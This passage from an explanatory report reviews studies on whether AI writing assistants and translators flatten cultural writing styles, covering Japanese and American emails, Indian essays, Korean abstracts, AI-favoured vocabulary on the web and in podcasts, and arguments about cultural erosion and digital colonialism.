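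There is little evidence that the AI changed which foods, festivals or public figures Indians chose. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

| What Indian participants chose | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi as favourite food | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |
| Christmas as favourite festival | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| An Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |

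If exactly three of the 60 Indians would have chosen sushi with or without AI suggestions, the chance of all three being in the AI group would be about 21 per cent. The difference for Christmas is negligible, and the one for public figures is smaller than its standard error. Agarwal's team acknowledges that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

The celebrity essays suggest that people resist the AI's suggestions when they have something definite in mind. Its first suggestions to Indians were almost all Western celebrities, and no Indian wrote about the first celebrity it suggested. An Indian who wants to write about the film star Shah Rukh Khan can easily reject Sylvester Stallone, but it is harder to notice that "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" has replaced something more specific.

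### Japanese and American emails

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) avoided the second-language problem by letting participants write in their native languages. Their analysis covers 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees, who each wrote three emails to an imaginary boss: one to ask for leave at short notice to attend a close friend's wedding, one to object to a change in how a project collected data, and one to refuse to lead a new client proposal.

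Everyone wrote their first email alone. For the next two, they could click a button to get a draft, then edit it or ignore it. One draft was in a direct, low-context style and the other in an indirect, high-context style. The researchers varied which style came first and which situation each draft addressed.

The refusal is similar to that of the employee in Osaka who wants to turn down a weekend project. Neither draft was rude, but only the direct one refused outright. It thanked the boss, explained the workload and said, "I can't accept the proposal assignment at this time," then offered to mentor a colleague or start a first draft. The indirect draft apologized, said "I find it difficult to take this on at this time" and asked whether the boss would consider someone else.

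Of the 89 Japanese participants who completed the tasks properly, 96.6 per cent generated both drafts, compared with 64.0 per cent of the 139 Americans. Some Americans who generated neither said that they wanted to express how they really felt or that they didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

Among the participants in the main analysis, 40 per cent of the Japanese said they used AI writing tools very often, compared with 15 per cent of the Americans. This does not show that Japanese workers in general are keener to use AI. In Microsoft's national estimates, though, a larger share of working-age people use generative AI in the United States than in Japan. The Japanese who sign up for this kind of online research may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

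The researchers scored the style of each email by counting markers of indirectness and politeness, such as hedges, apologies and polite forms of request, per 100 words. A bilingual coder counted the markers after the Japanese emails were translated into English. Japanese participants scored higher than Americans when they wrote alone, as the usual account of the two cultures predicts. The table shows how much of each final email came from the draft, and how its score differed from that of the same person's unaided email.

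| | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese: share of text from the draft | 86.9% | 90.4% |
| Japanese: change in style score | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| Americans: share of text from the draft | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Americans: change in style score | −0.53 | +4.90 |

The drafts clearly affected the emails, because the same people wrote more directly with one draft and less directly with the other. Americans adopted a Japanese style about as readily as Japanese participants adopted an American one, so the experiment does not support the idea that only non-Western writers give up their style.

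### Why a mismatched draft changes the text more

Sakai's team concludes that drafts are more disruptive when they clash with the writer's culture. But near-total copying would produce this pattern even if culture had no effect on how people respond to drafts. If a writer's own additions keep their usual style, then roughly

change in style = share of text from the draft × (draft's score − writer's usual score)

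Suppose Japanese writers usually score 10.5 and Americans 6.5, the direct draft scores 6 and the indirect one 11, and everyone sends the draft without reading it.

| | Usual score | Change with direct draft | Change with indirect draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 10.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| Americans | 6.5 | −0.5 | +4.5 |

These imaginary writers ignore style, yet their results look much like those of real writers. A mismatched draft changes their emails more because it is further from what they would have written.

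The experiment does contain a sign of cultural resistance, but among the Japanese participants. The emails people wrote with the two drafts differed by 5.43 points for Americans and 3.93 for Japanese participants. Both groups started from versions of the same drafts, so the Japanese participants seem to have edited out more of the difference. Sakai's team suggests that an email to a superior that is not polite enough carries a greater social risk in Japan than an overly polite one does in the United States.

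A small edit can be enough to avoid that risk, since replacing a tenth of an email leaves room to add an apology or soften a refusal. The retained-text share also misses deletions, so someone who removed a blunt sentence and sent the rest unchanged would still score 100 per cent.

The drafts also erased most differences between individuals. In the researchers' statistical model, someone whose unaided email scored ten points higher than a colleague's would score only about 0.7 points higher when both used the same draft. Some of this would have happened without AI, since the same person may write more politely about one subject than another. The researchers would have needed a second unaided email from each person to measure how much. But one would expect most differences to disappear when everyone starts from the same draft and changes about a tenth of it. An AI that always wrote in a suitably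 Japanese style could preserve the average difference between Japan and the United States while making Japanese people's emails much more alike.

The figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose drafts that differed as much as possible. They had three AI models write drafts for nine situations, using prompts in English and Japanese. For each type of email, they kept the situation in which the highest and lowest scores were furthest apart. All three direct drafts came from English prompts, and all three indirect ones came from Japanese prompts. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese would therefore be less likely to get one as direct as the three from English prompts.

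| Average style score of drafts | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |

Across the models, changing the language of the prompt made a difference of only 2.73 points, about half the gap between the emails Americans wrote with each of the two chosen drafts. The choice of model also matters, since Claude's drafts from English prompts were on average slightly more indirect than GPT-5.5's from Japanese prompts.

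The main analysis also leaves out everyone who did not generate both drafts, which removed 50 Americans but only three Japanese participants. If their emails had not changed at all, including them would lower the average change with a mismatched draft from 4.90 points to about 3.1 for Americans and from 3.70 to about 3.6 for Japanese participants, making the effect larger in Japan. The true averages were probably a little higher, since some of the excluded people did use one draft. Sakai's figures are useful for estimating how a draft affects people who use it, but predicting how an email program would change a whole workforce's writing also requires counting the people who never generate a draft.

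### Translation between English and Japanese

An AI translator can change how polite a message sounds, even when a person wrote the original without AI help. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from English into Japanese. American employees had written the emails as if to a supervisor, to ask for more time, decline an event outside working hours, disagree with a timeline, apologize for incorrect data and express thanks.

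The researchers gave the model three sets of instructions. In the shortest, they asked only for a translation. In a longer version, they told the model to act as an experienced business translator, explained that an American was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for respectful language that followed Japanese norms. In the longest, they added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette.

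With the short instructions, the model addressed the supervisor by first name and added *-san* or *-sama*, suffixes that show respect. It used family names when the instructions identified the reader as a Japanese supervisor, and job titles when they also explained the etiquette. Both longer versions produced more intensified apologies and thanks. But none of the instructions made the emails consistently less direct, so the model changed forms of address and courtesies more than how the writers made their requests.

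Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7, imagining that they were the supervisor.

| Instructions to the model | Appropriate tone | Willingness to do what the email asked |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Translate for a Japanese supervisor | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| The same, with an explanation of etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Readers found even the basic translations fairly appropriate. Describing the reader produced about two thirds of the total improvement in tone, and the further gain from explaining etiquette was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The researchers recommend adding a line about the reader's culture, but their own instructions also asked for politeness and told the model to act as an expert translator. Readers did not rate any emails written by Japanese employees, so it is unclear how close the best translations came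 to a native speaker's email.

An American who writes to Osaka could reasonably follow this advice, since it adds only one sentence. Translating in the other direction carries a different risk, which the researchers describe but did not test. If an American asks whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m., a Japanese colleague may signal hesitation by replying "It is possible," which sounds like a yes when translated literally. A translator that changed the reply to "probably not" would sometimes prevent a missed deadline, but would wrongly convey a refusal whenever the colleague meant the words literally.

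### Showing writers the AI's values

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce reliance by telling writers that an AI can have values. They put 15 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4o and displayed its answers in bar charts, for example on the importance of family, work and religion. Some participants saw only the AI's answers, and others saw them beside their own. Participants then wrote two short texts with suggestions from the same model.

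The researchers report that the charts reduced the AI's share of the text by 20 per cent on average. The reduction varied a good deal between the groups.

| What participants did before writing | AI's share of the text | Similarity between essays |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the questions themselves, saw no chart | 36.4% | 0.531 |
| Saw the AI's answers | 23.8% | 0.462 |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers | 29.7% | 0.581 |
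| Answered the questions, then saw both sets of answers | 32.2% | 0.596 |

Only the group that saw the AI's answers without first answering the survey questions used significantly less AI text than the group without a chart. Its essays were also more varied than those of the group without a chart, while the essays of the other two groups with charts were more alike. But this group both saw the AI's answers and skipped the survey, so it differed from the group without a chart in two ways. The fairest comparison is between people who answered the questions and saw no chart and those who answered them and then saw the AI's answers. The AI's share of the text was 18 per cent lower in the second group, but this difference could be due to chance.

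The statistics have other weaknesses. An overall test found no significant difference among the four groups in how much AI text they kept (p = 0.127). The comparisons between groups also treated each person's two essays as independent. If people who kept a lot of AI text in one essay also did so in the other, the result for the successful group is less certain than it appears.

The charts could hardly have helped people spot biased suggestions, because the researchers found that most suggestions had nothing to do with the values the charts displayed. The charts may instead have made people warier of the AI in general. That wariness can keep clichés out of an essay about Diwali, but it may also make someone reject a good suggestion for a sentence they are struggling to write in English.

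The result is compatible with the experiments in which warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't stop it from shifting people's attitudes, because Gao's team measured how much text people kept, not whether they changed their minds.

### What writers gain

People usually benefit from keeping an AI's words, most obviously by saving time. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI reduced the average time per task from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35 per cent) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30 per cent). The difference between the countries is not statistically significant.

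The researchers nonetheless concluded that Americans benefited more, because Indians wrote fewer words per second for each suggestion they accepted. This measure falls as a writer accepts more suggestions, even if every suggestion is equally useful. Suppose a writer produces 0.25 words per second alone and each accepted suggestion adds 0.02. With three suggestions, the speed is 0.31, or about 0.10 per suggestion. With six, it is 0.37, or about 0.06 per suggestion. The time savings are a better guide, and they give no reason to think that Indians gained less. The researchers did not have anyone judge whether the faster essays were better or worse.

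For people who write in a second language, better English may matter more than speed. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) notes that language models have helped English learners with grammar, spelling, punctuation and vocabulary, and that weaker writers have benefited most. It adds that earlier models could not completely hide a student's lack of skill.

Scientists have a reason to use this help because they often have to publish in English. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that papers with signs of AI assistance more often have first authors in countries where English is not the main language. These scientists may be publishing work they would have struggled to write up before, or they may use AI more for papers they would have published anyway.

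*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) follows individual authors before and after they started using AI, and compares them with similar authors who did not. Its findings suggest that AI eases writing in a second language enough to shift some scientific output towards countries where English is not the native language. If so, AI may bring more researchers from these countries into the scientific literature, even as it makes texts more alike in style.

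This help may also push their writing towards American English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) argues that this happens to non-native writers because so much of the models' training text is American. Many scientists would willingly accept the change, since journal reviewers are likely to complain about unidiomatic English and probably won't mind losing the author's usual phrasing. An Indian novelist or an office worker writing to Indian colleagues has less reason to accept it.

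Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy AI users considered their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but were about as satisfied with them. Participants chose how much to use the AI, so the heavy users may have cared less about their voice to begin with. The essay topic also mattered little to their lives, and they might have been less satisfied with an impersonal wedding speech.

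Sakai and colleagues asked participants which of the two email drafts had felt more natural or appropriate. Among Japanese participants, 49 per cent preferred the indirect draft, 19 per cent preferred the direct one and 23 per cent found both equally natural. Among American participants, 30 per cent preferred the direct draft, 22 per cent preferred the indirect one and 40 per cent found both equally natural. So less than half of each group preferred the draft that matched their national style. This is a reason to let writers choose a style instead of setting it automatically from their location.

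The people who receive these emails might judge them differently. Tenzer's team asked Japanese readers about translations, but neither Agarwal's nor Sakai's team asked anyone how they would react to receiving the AI-assisted emails. Sakai's team has collected 771 emails, including those from people who did not use the drafts. Japanese and American managers could rate these emails without knowing how each was written, which would show whether a direct refusal from someone in Osaka causes offence.

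## Whether dependence on AI erodes local cultural expression over time

Japanese and American office workers who wrote without AI still wrote noticeably different emails in 2026. Yalda Daryani, Morteza Dehghani and Zhivar Sourati expect such differences to fade as people depend more on AI, in an opinion piece that USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarizes. They say that chatbots mostly reflect the outlook of a narrow group of people, that differences in style disappear when millions of people use chatbots to draft messages, and that the resulting text then trains the next models. Daryani adds that nobody can bring back languages and traditions once they are gone. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) extends the concern from language to perspectives and reasoning, but says there is still much to learn.

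The erosion argument needs four premises:

1. Many people rely on a few models that give similar answers.
2. Texts that people write with these models lose local features.
3. People carry the change into what they write and say without AI.
4. Nothing offsets the loss.

If the third premise is false, a local style will return whenever people write without AI. Researchers have good evidence that AI has changed published writing, and some evidence that English speakers pick up AI's vocabulary. None of the large studies of speech and print described here measured whether a local style is disappearing from what people write or say on their own.

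### Similar answers from different models

*Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots and 44 per cent used ChatGPT, so about nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT. Spreading users across more chatbots would preserve variety only if the chatbots gave different answers.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured similarity with embeddings like those in the experiment with Indian and American writers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 between the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American GPT-4o. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

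Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang's team used too low a baseline when they compared these scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. Schaeffer's team found that even when such answers expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subjects and formats don't explain all of the similarity.

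Schaeffer's team also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects tested. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so perhaps most people would choose a river too. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers were substantially more alike than people's, even after controlling for how the answers were structured, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026).

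The first premise is therefore probably true, though nobody knows how much models and people differ on everyday requests. The difference depends on how people use the models, since Schaeffer's team got more varied answers by changing the prompt.

### Published writing since 2022

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, from a sample of more than 5 million pages collected since 2019, that nearly 25 per cent of webpages contained AI-generated text by August 2026. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026, but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Differences in sampling and detection software probably explain the first study's higher figure. Its wider range of languages can't, because it found more AI text in English than in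 other languages.

Both figures may overstate how much AI text people read, and therefore how much it influences their writing style. The larger study found the least AI text on the most central pages of the web, and Bestvater's team found signs of it on only about 1 per cent of pages from American universities and government bodies.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted words that AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, and was still 26 in early 2026. From early 2024 to early 2026, the rate of em dashes doubled and the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship more than doubled. The words that models overuse change over time, so researchers who track an old list may miss newer AI influence.

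A rise in AI vocabulary doesn't establish that writing has become more uniform. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring how much writing complexity varied between texts. When AI models polished human-written texts, this variance fell by 21 to 50 per cent. The variance also declined after ChatGPT's release in all three collections the researchers examined: 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch and 80,238 computer science abstracts.

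The link between this decline and AI is less certain. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, although it fell faster afterwards. The researchers tested whether the share of AI-written texts predicted later changes in variance, and found that it did for the Reddit stories but not for the news articles. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it had to estimate about 40 coefficients from about 62 months of data. With so many coefficients, a model can fit chance fluctuations.

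Other studies of English news have found little change in variety. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (2025) found more AI-style words in articles from 2024 than in older ones, but one measure of vocabulary diversity had risen and two had barely changed. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found that the grammar and vocabulary of *New York Times* articles had changed little between the two years it compared, whereas newer AI models wrote less varied text than older ones.

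Researchers who write in English as a second language may be moving towards American writing norms. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) examined 5.65 million papers with at least one author based in a non-English-speaking country. It flagged papers as AI-assisted if the title or abstract contained a word whose use had at least quadrupled since 2021, then measured how similar each paper was to American papers from the same field and year. Compared with unflagged papers, the flagged ones had moved 0.15 per cent closer to the American papers by 2023 and 0.4 per cent by 2024. The 2024 shift is only about a tenth of the standard deviation between papers.

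Some of this movement may be towards AI style, as in the experiment with Indian and American writers. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that both native and non-native English speakers who used GPT moved towards its style, but women who used it showed no significant trend.

### Korean abstracts and news in 34 languages

The most detailed evidence outside English comes from Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, who analysed 398,296 abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026. Lee estimated how common each word would have been if its trend before 2023 had continued. If AI is the only reason a word became more common than that, then

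minimum share of AI-processed abstracts = actual share containing the word − expected share

The verb *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4 per cent of abstracts in 2026, compared with an expected 5.3 per cent. At least 16.1 per cent of the abstracts had therefore passed through an AI. Lee also used a set of words instead of one, and put the minimum at 7.8 per cent in 2024, 20.6 per cent in 2025 and 33.0 per cent in 2026.

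Lee ran the same calculation on years before ChatGPT, when the result should be zero, and never got more than 2.9 per cent for the set of words. A change in research topics could also make some words more common. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as stylistic, the minimum for 2026 fell to 14.7 per cent.

Korean scholars seem to be using some plain expressions less often in their abstracts. The verb *araboda* ("look into") fell to a quarter of its expected frequency. Typical signs of translation from English also became rarer as AI-favored words spread, so the abstracts may be moving towards a stiff, formal Korean rather than one that reads like translated English.

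The data also suggest that AI rewrote whole abstracts, rather than Korean scholars gradually picking up single words. In 2026, the older verb *salpyeoboda* ("examine") appeared in 7.3 per cent of abstracts that contained an AI-favored word and 12.7 per cent of those that didn't. But Lee can't rule out that scholars had adopted the entire style themselves, which would produce the same pattern.

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had a GPT model complete half-finished news sentences in 34 languages and listed the 20 words it overused most in each, compared with the journalists. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became more common in the news in 26 of the languages. On average, their use rose by 15.1 per cent, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5 per cent. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the model's overused words in 24 languages.

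But the AI-favored words fell by 29.9 per cent in Japanese news and by 22.2 per cent in Korean news. Lee found no sign of AI in Korean abstracts until late 2024, so Juzek's data may end too early to detect a rise in Korean, but that wouldn't explain a fall. Juzek thinks the falls may come from changes in which news sites the collection covers, which could also have inflated some of the increases. Juzek cautions that the results don't mean languages are becoming more similar overall.

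### From chatbots into speech

People can paste a chatbot's words into an email without adopting them, but they can't do that in a spontaneous conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version of their paper uses 824,634 English episodes that software classified as unscripted, the most recent from April 2026.

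The researchers estimated how common each AI-favored word would have been without ChatGPT by using a combination of words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids. Before ChatGPT's release, the combined use of these words had followed the same path as the AI-favored word. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than expected in science and technology podcasts and 9 per cent more common in a general sample of podcasts. In sports podcasts, it became slightly less common. Of the 36 words that GPT models favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so.

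The researchers then tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. They had 496 native English speakers play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 3 per cent of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

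Because the researchers randomly chose the synonym, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But three minutes is short, and the shift in values after a conversation with AI had largely faded by the next task. Yakura's team also notes that people pick up words from each other to a similar extent. Chatbots may differ because so many people talk to the same few of them.

A Texan who starts to say "meticulous" instead of "careful" still sounds Texan. To support the third premise fully, researchers would have to show that people are giving up dialect words, proverbs or polite formulas, none of which the podcast study examined. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-favored words in unscripted English, weaker than the rise in writing. It suggests that AI may be speeding up changes that had already begun.

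*Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a paper arguing that customer-service chatbots lead people to adapt to machines. The paper proposes a theory that nobody has yet tested in the real world, so it isn't evidence that this is happening.

### A simple illustration

Some invented numbers show why imitation matters so much. Suppose a community's writing starts with a distinctiveness of 100, people write a share *a* of their messages with AI, and each of those messages loses a share *c* of its distinctiveness. The average is then

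average distinctiveness = 100 × (1 − a × c)

If *a* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.3, the average falls to 88. It stays there while people keep using AI in the same way, and returns to 100 as soon as they stop.

Now suppose people imitate what they read, so that each year their unassisted writing moves a tenth of the way towards the average message, which is 12 per cent less distinctive. Their unassisted writing then loses 1.2 per cent (0.1 × 0.12) of its distinctiveness every year, and AI removes a further 12 per cent from the average message.

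Finally, suppose novelists, comedians and teenagers keep renewing the local style, so that each year unassisted writing also regains a tenth of what it has lost since the start.

| Average distinctiveness of all messages | At first | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use only | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| AI use and imitation | 88 | 78 | 48 |
| AI use, imitation and renewal | 88 | 81 | 79 |

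With imitation alone, the decline never stops, because the AI in this example always removes the same share of what is left. If the AI instead pulled everyone towards one fixed style, the decline would end once people wrote in that style unaided. With renewal, the average settles at about 79.

In the example with imitation alone, unassisted writing loses less than 5 per cent of its distinctiveness in the first four years, which is about as long as ChatGPT has existed. Researchers could easily miss a change that small in noisy data, so the lack of evidence for local erosion isn't strong evidence against it.

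### What might offset the loss

The use of "delve" in podcasts began to fall in mid-2024, and by early 2026 it was 35 per cent below the expected level in the general sample. This was around the time that the press and social media made the word known as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models also stopped favoring it. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoid words that might make them seem inauthentic. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels, perhaps because fewer people associate them with chatbots. Someone who drops "delve" may also replace it with "explore" rather than a local expression.

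Dehghani expects people who don't use AI to start writing like it too, because they want their writing to sound influential (Axios, *AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026). If AI style loses its prestige, the same motive could lead people to avoid it.

Developers could also make assistants that write more like their users. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that people accepted about five percentage points more AI text when the suggestions matched their own style, and felt more strongly that the result was theirs. In the illustration, such an assistant might raise *a* while lowering *c*. Whether it would preserve a regional style depends on how well the model can reproduce that style.

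Models learn mostly from writing. *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (Schneier and Palmer, 2026) points out that this leaves out ordinary talk, which is most of the language people produce. New local expressions often start in talk, so they may reach the models late or never. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* notes that models tend to work less well in smaller languages, especially mainly spoken ones. People may use AI less in those languages, which would protect the languages' style, or switch to a bigger language to use it, which would harm the smaller languages more than a change of style would.

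### Separating AI from other causes

A simple comparison of texts from before and after 2022 can be misleading. In Filimonovic and colleagues' data, life science papers became less similar to American ones in 2023, probably because scientists everywhere had been writing about COVID-19 and then returned to their usual subjects. Lee's calculations for earlier years and the word combinations in the podcast study help rule out trends that began before ChatGPT.

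Another method is difference-in-differences, which *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) applied to scientists' abstracts:

effect of AI = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group

The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Filimonovic and colleagues also used it, but they identified AI-assisted papers by words associated with AI writing. Some authors use those words without AI, and others remove them from an AI's draft.

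A sudden loss of access makes a better comparison, because users don't choose it. On March 31, 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users there. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers' work in Italy with that in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. Researchers could compare Italian and French writing in the same way. But because the ban lasted only about a month, early in ChatGPT's history, they could measure how much AI help changed texts at the time, but not gradual changes in people's own style.

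According to *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, stronger evidence would require following individual speakers for years and recording their AI use, exposure to AI text and word choices. To study local erosion, linguists from each community would also have to choose in advance which features to track, such as honorifics in Osaka or proverbs in Lagos, and collect speech and writing that people produced without AI. Randomly assigning participants either an assistant that writes in the local style or a standard one would show whether the assistant's style causes the change.

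### Colonialism, borrowing and choice

The researcher Michael Kwet used the term digital colonialism in 2019 for American companies' control of the software, hardware and networks that poorer countries depend on. Applied to language, the charge is that a few foreign companies decide what counts as polite or professional, and that people elsewhere have no say. For example, Daryani and colleagues write that companies hire people in many countries to judge models' answers, but train them to apply standardized Western criteria.

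The concern about power doesn't depend on everyone sounding American. Korean abstracts can become more formally Korean and still follow a style that no Korean institution chose. The history of "delve" also supports this concern, because one company could make a word more or less common in millions of texts by changing its model.

Critics can reply that cultures have always borrowed. Japanese people write partly in characters from China, and few people consider Japanese literature less Japanese for it. But borrowing that now seems natural may have begun with domination, as when English took thousands of words from French after the Norman Conquest. AI may also spread faster than earlier influences and lead more societies to borrow from the same source at once.

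Another reply is that AI lets more people be heard. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the shift towards American scientific English was strongest in papers by teams from a single country whose language is distant from English, and in less influential journals. These writers have had the most trouble with English and the least access to professional editors. The researchers leave open whether the result is real inclusion or greater dependence on one standard.

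AI could also make it cheaper to publish in local languages, for example by helping a teacher in Nigeria write a Yoruba textbook that no publisher would pay for. Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that measured whether this is happening. The Korean abstracts do show that scholars use AI to write in their own language as well as in English.

Users may also want the change. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) quotes some Black users who used AI editing to make their writing sound more professional. But one pointed out that such tools may mark words Black people use as misspelled, and called this exclusionary. A person can freely choose the standard style and still resent that employers reward it. If AI couldn't offer that style, employers would still expect it, and users would lose an easy way to produce it.

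### Harms to identity, autonomy and the stock of ideas

People who warn of erosion have different harms in mind, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. One is harm to identity, in which people's words no longer show who they are or where they come from. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) measured how much less accurately software could identify a text's author after an AI rewrote it. Rewriting substantially weakened the clues to authorship in personal messages. Friends might still recognize the author because they know the person and the context.

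A tool harms people's autonomy when it steers them without their noticing or agreeing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) argues that writing assistants influence what people think and write about, as well as how they phrase it. An assistant that imitated a user's style perfectly could still do this. The picture-guessing game suggests that people also pick up words without noticing, though saying "mug" instead of "cup" for a few minutes is hardly a threat to their independence.

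If AI advice narrows the range of ideas in circulation, it harms the whole society, even if no individual is worse off. For example, if AI models suggest a river to most people who ask for a metaphor about time, each person may be satisfied, but readers will encounter fewer other metaphors. Asking models for several different ideas could reduce this harm, though it wouldn't make anyone's style more personal.

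A change that one person accepts can also leave others worse off. If the employee in Osaka knowingly switches to blunt refusals because they take less time, the assistant has not overridden the employee's judgment. But new colleagues who learn how to write to a manager by reading old emails will have fewer examples of how to refuse indirectly.
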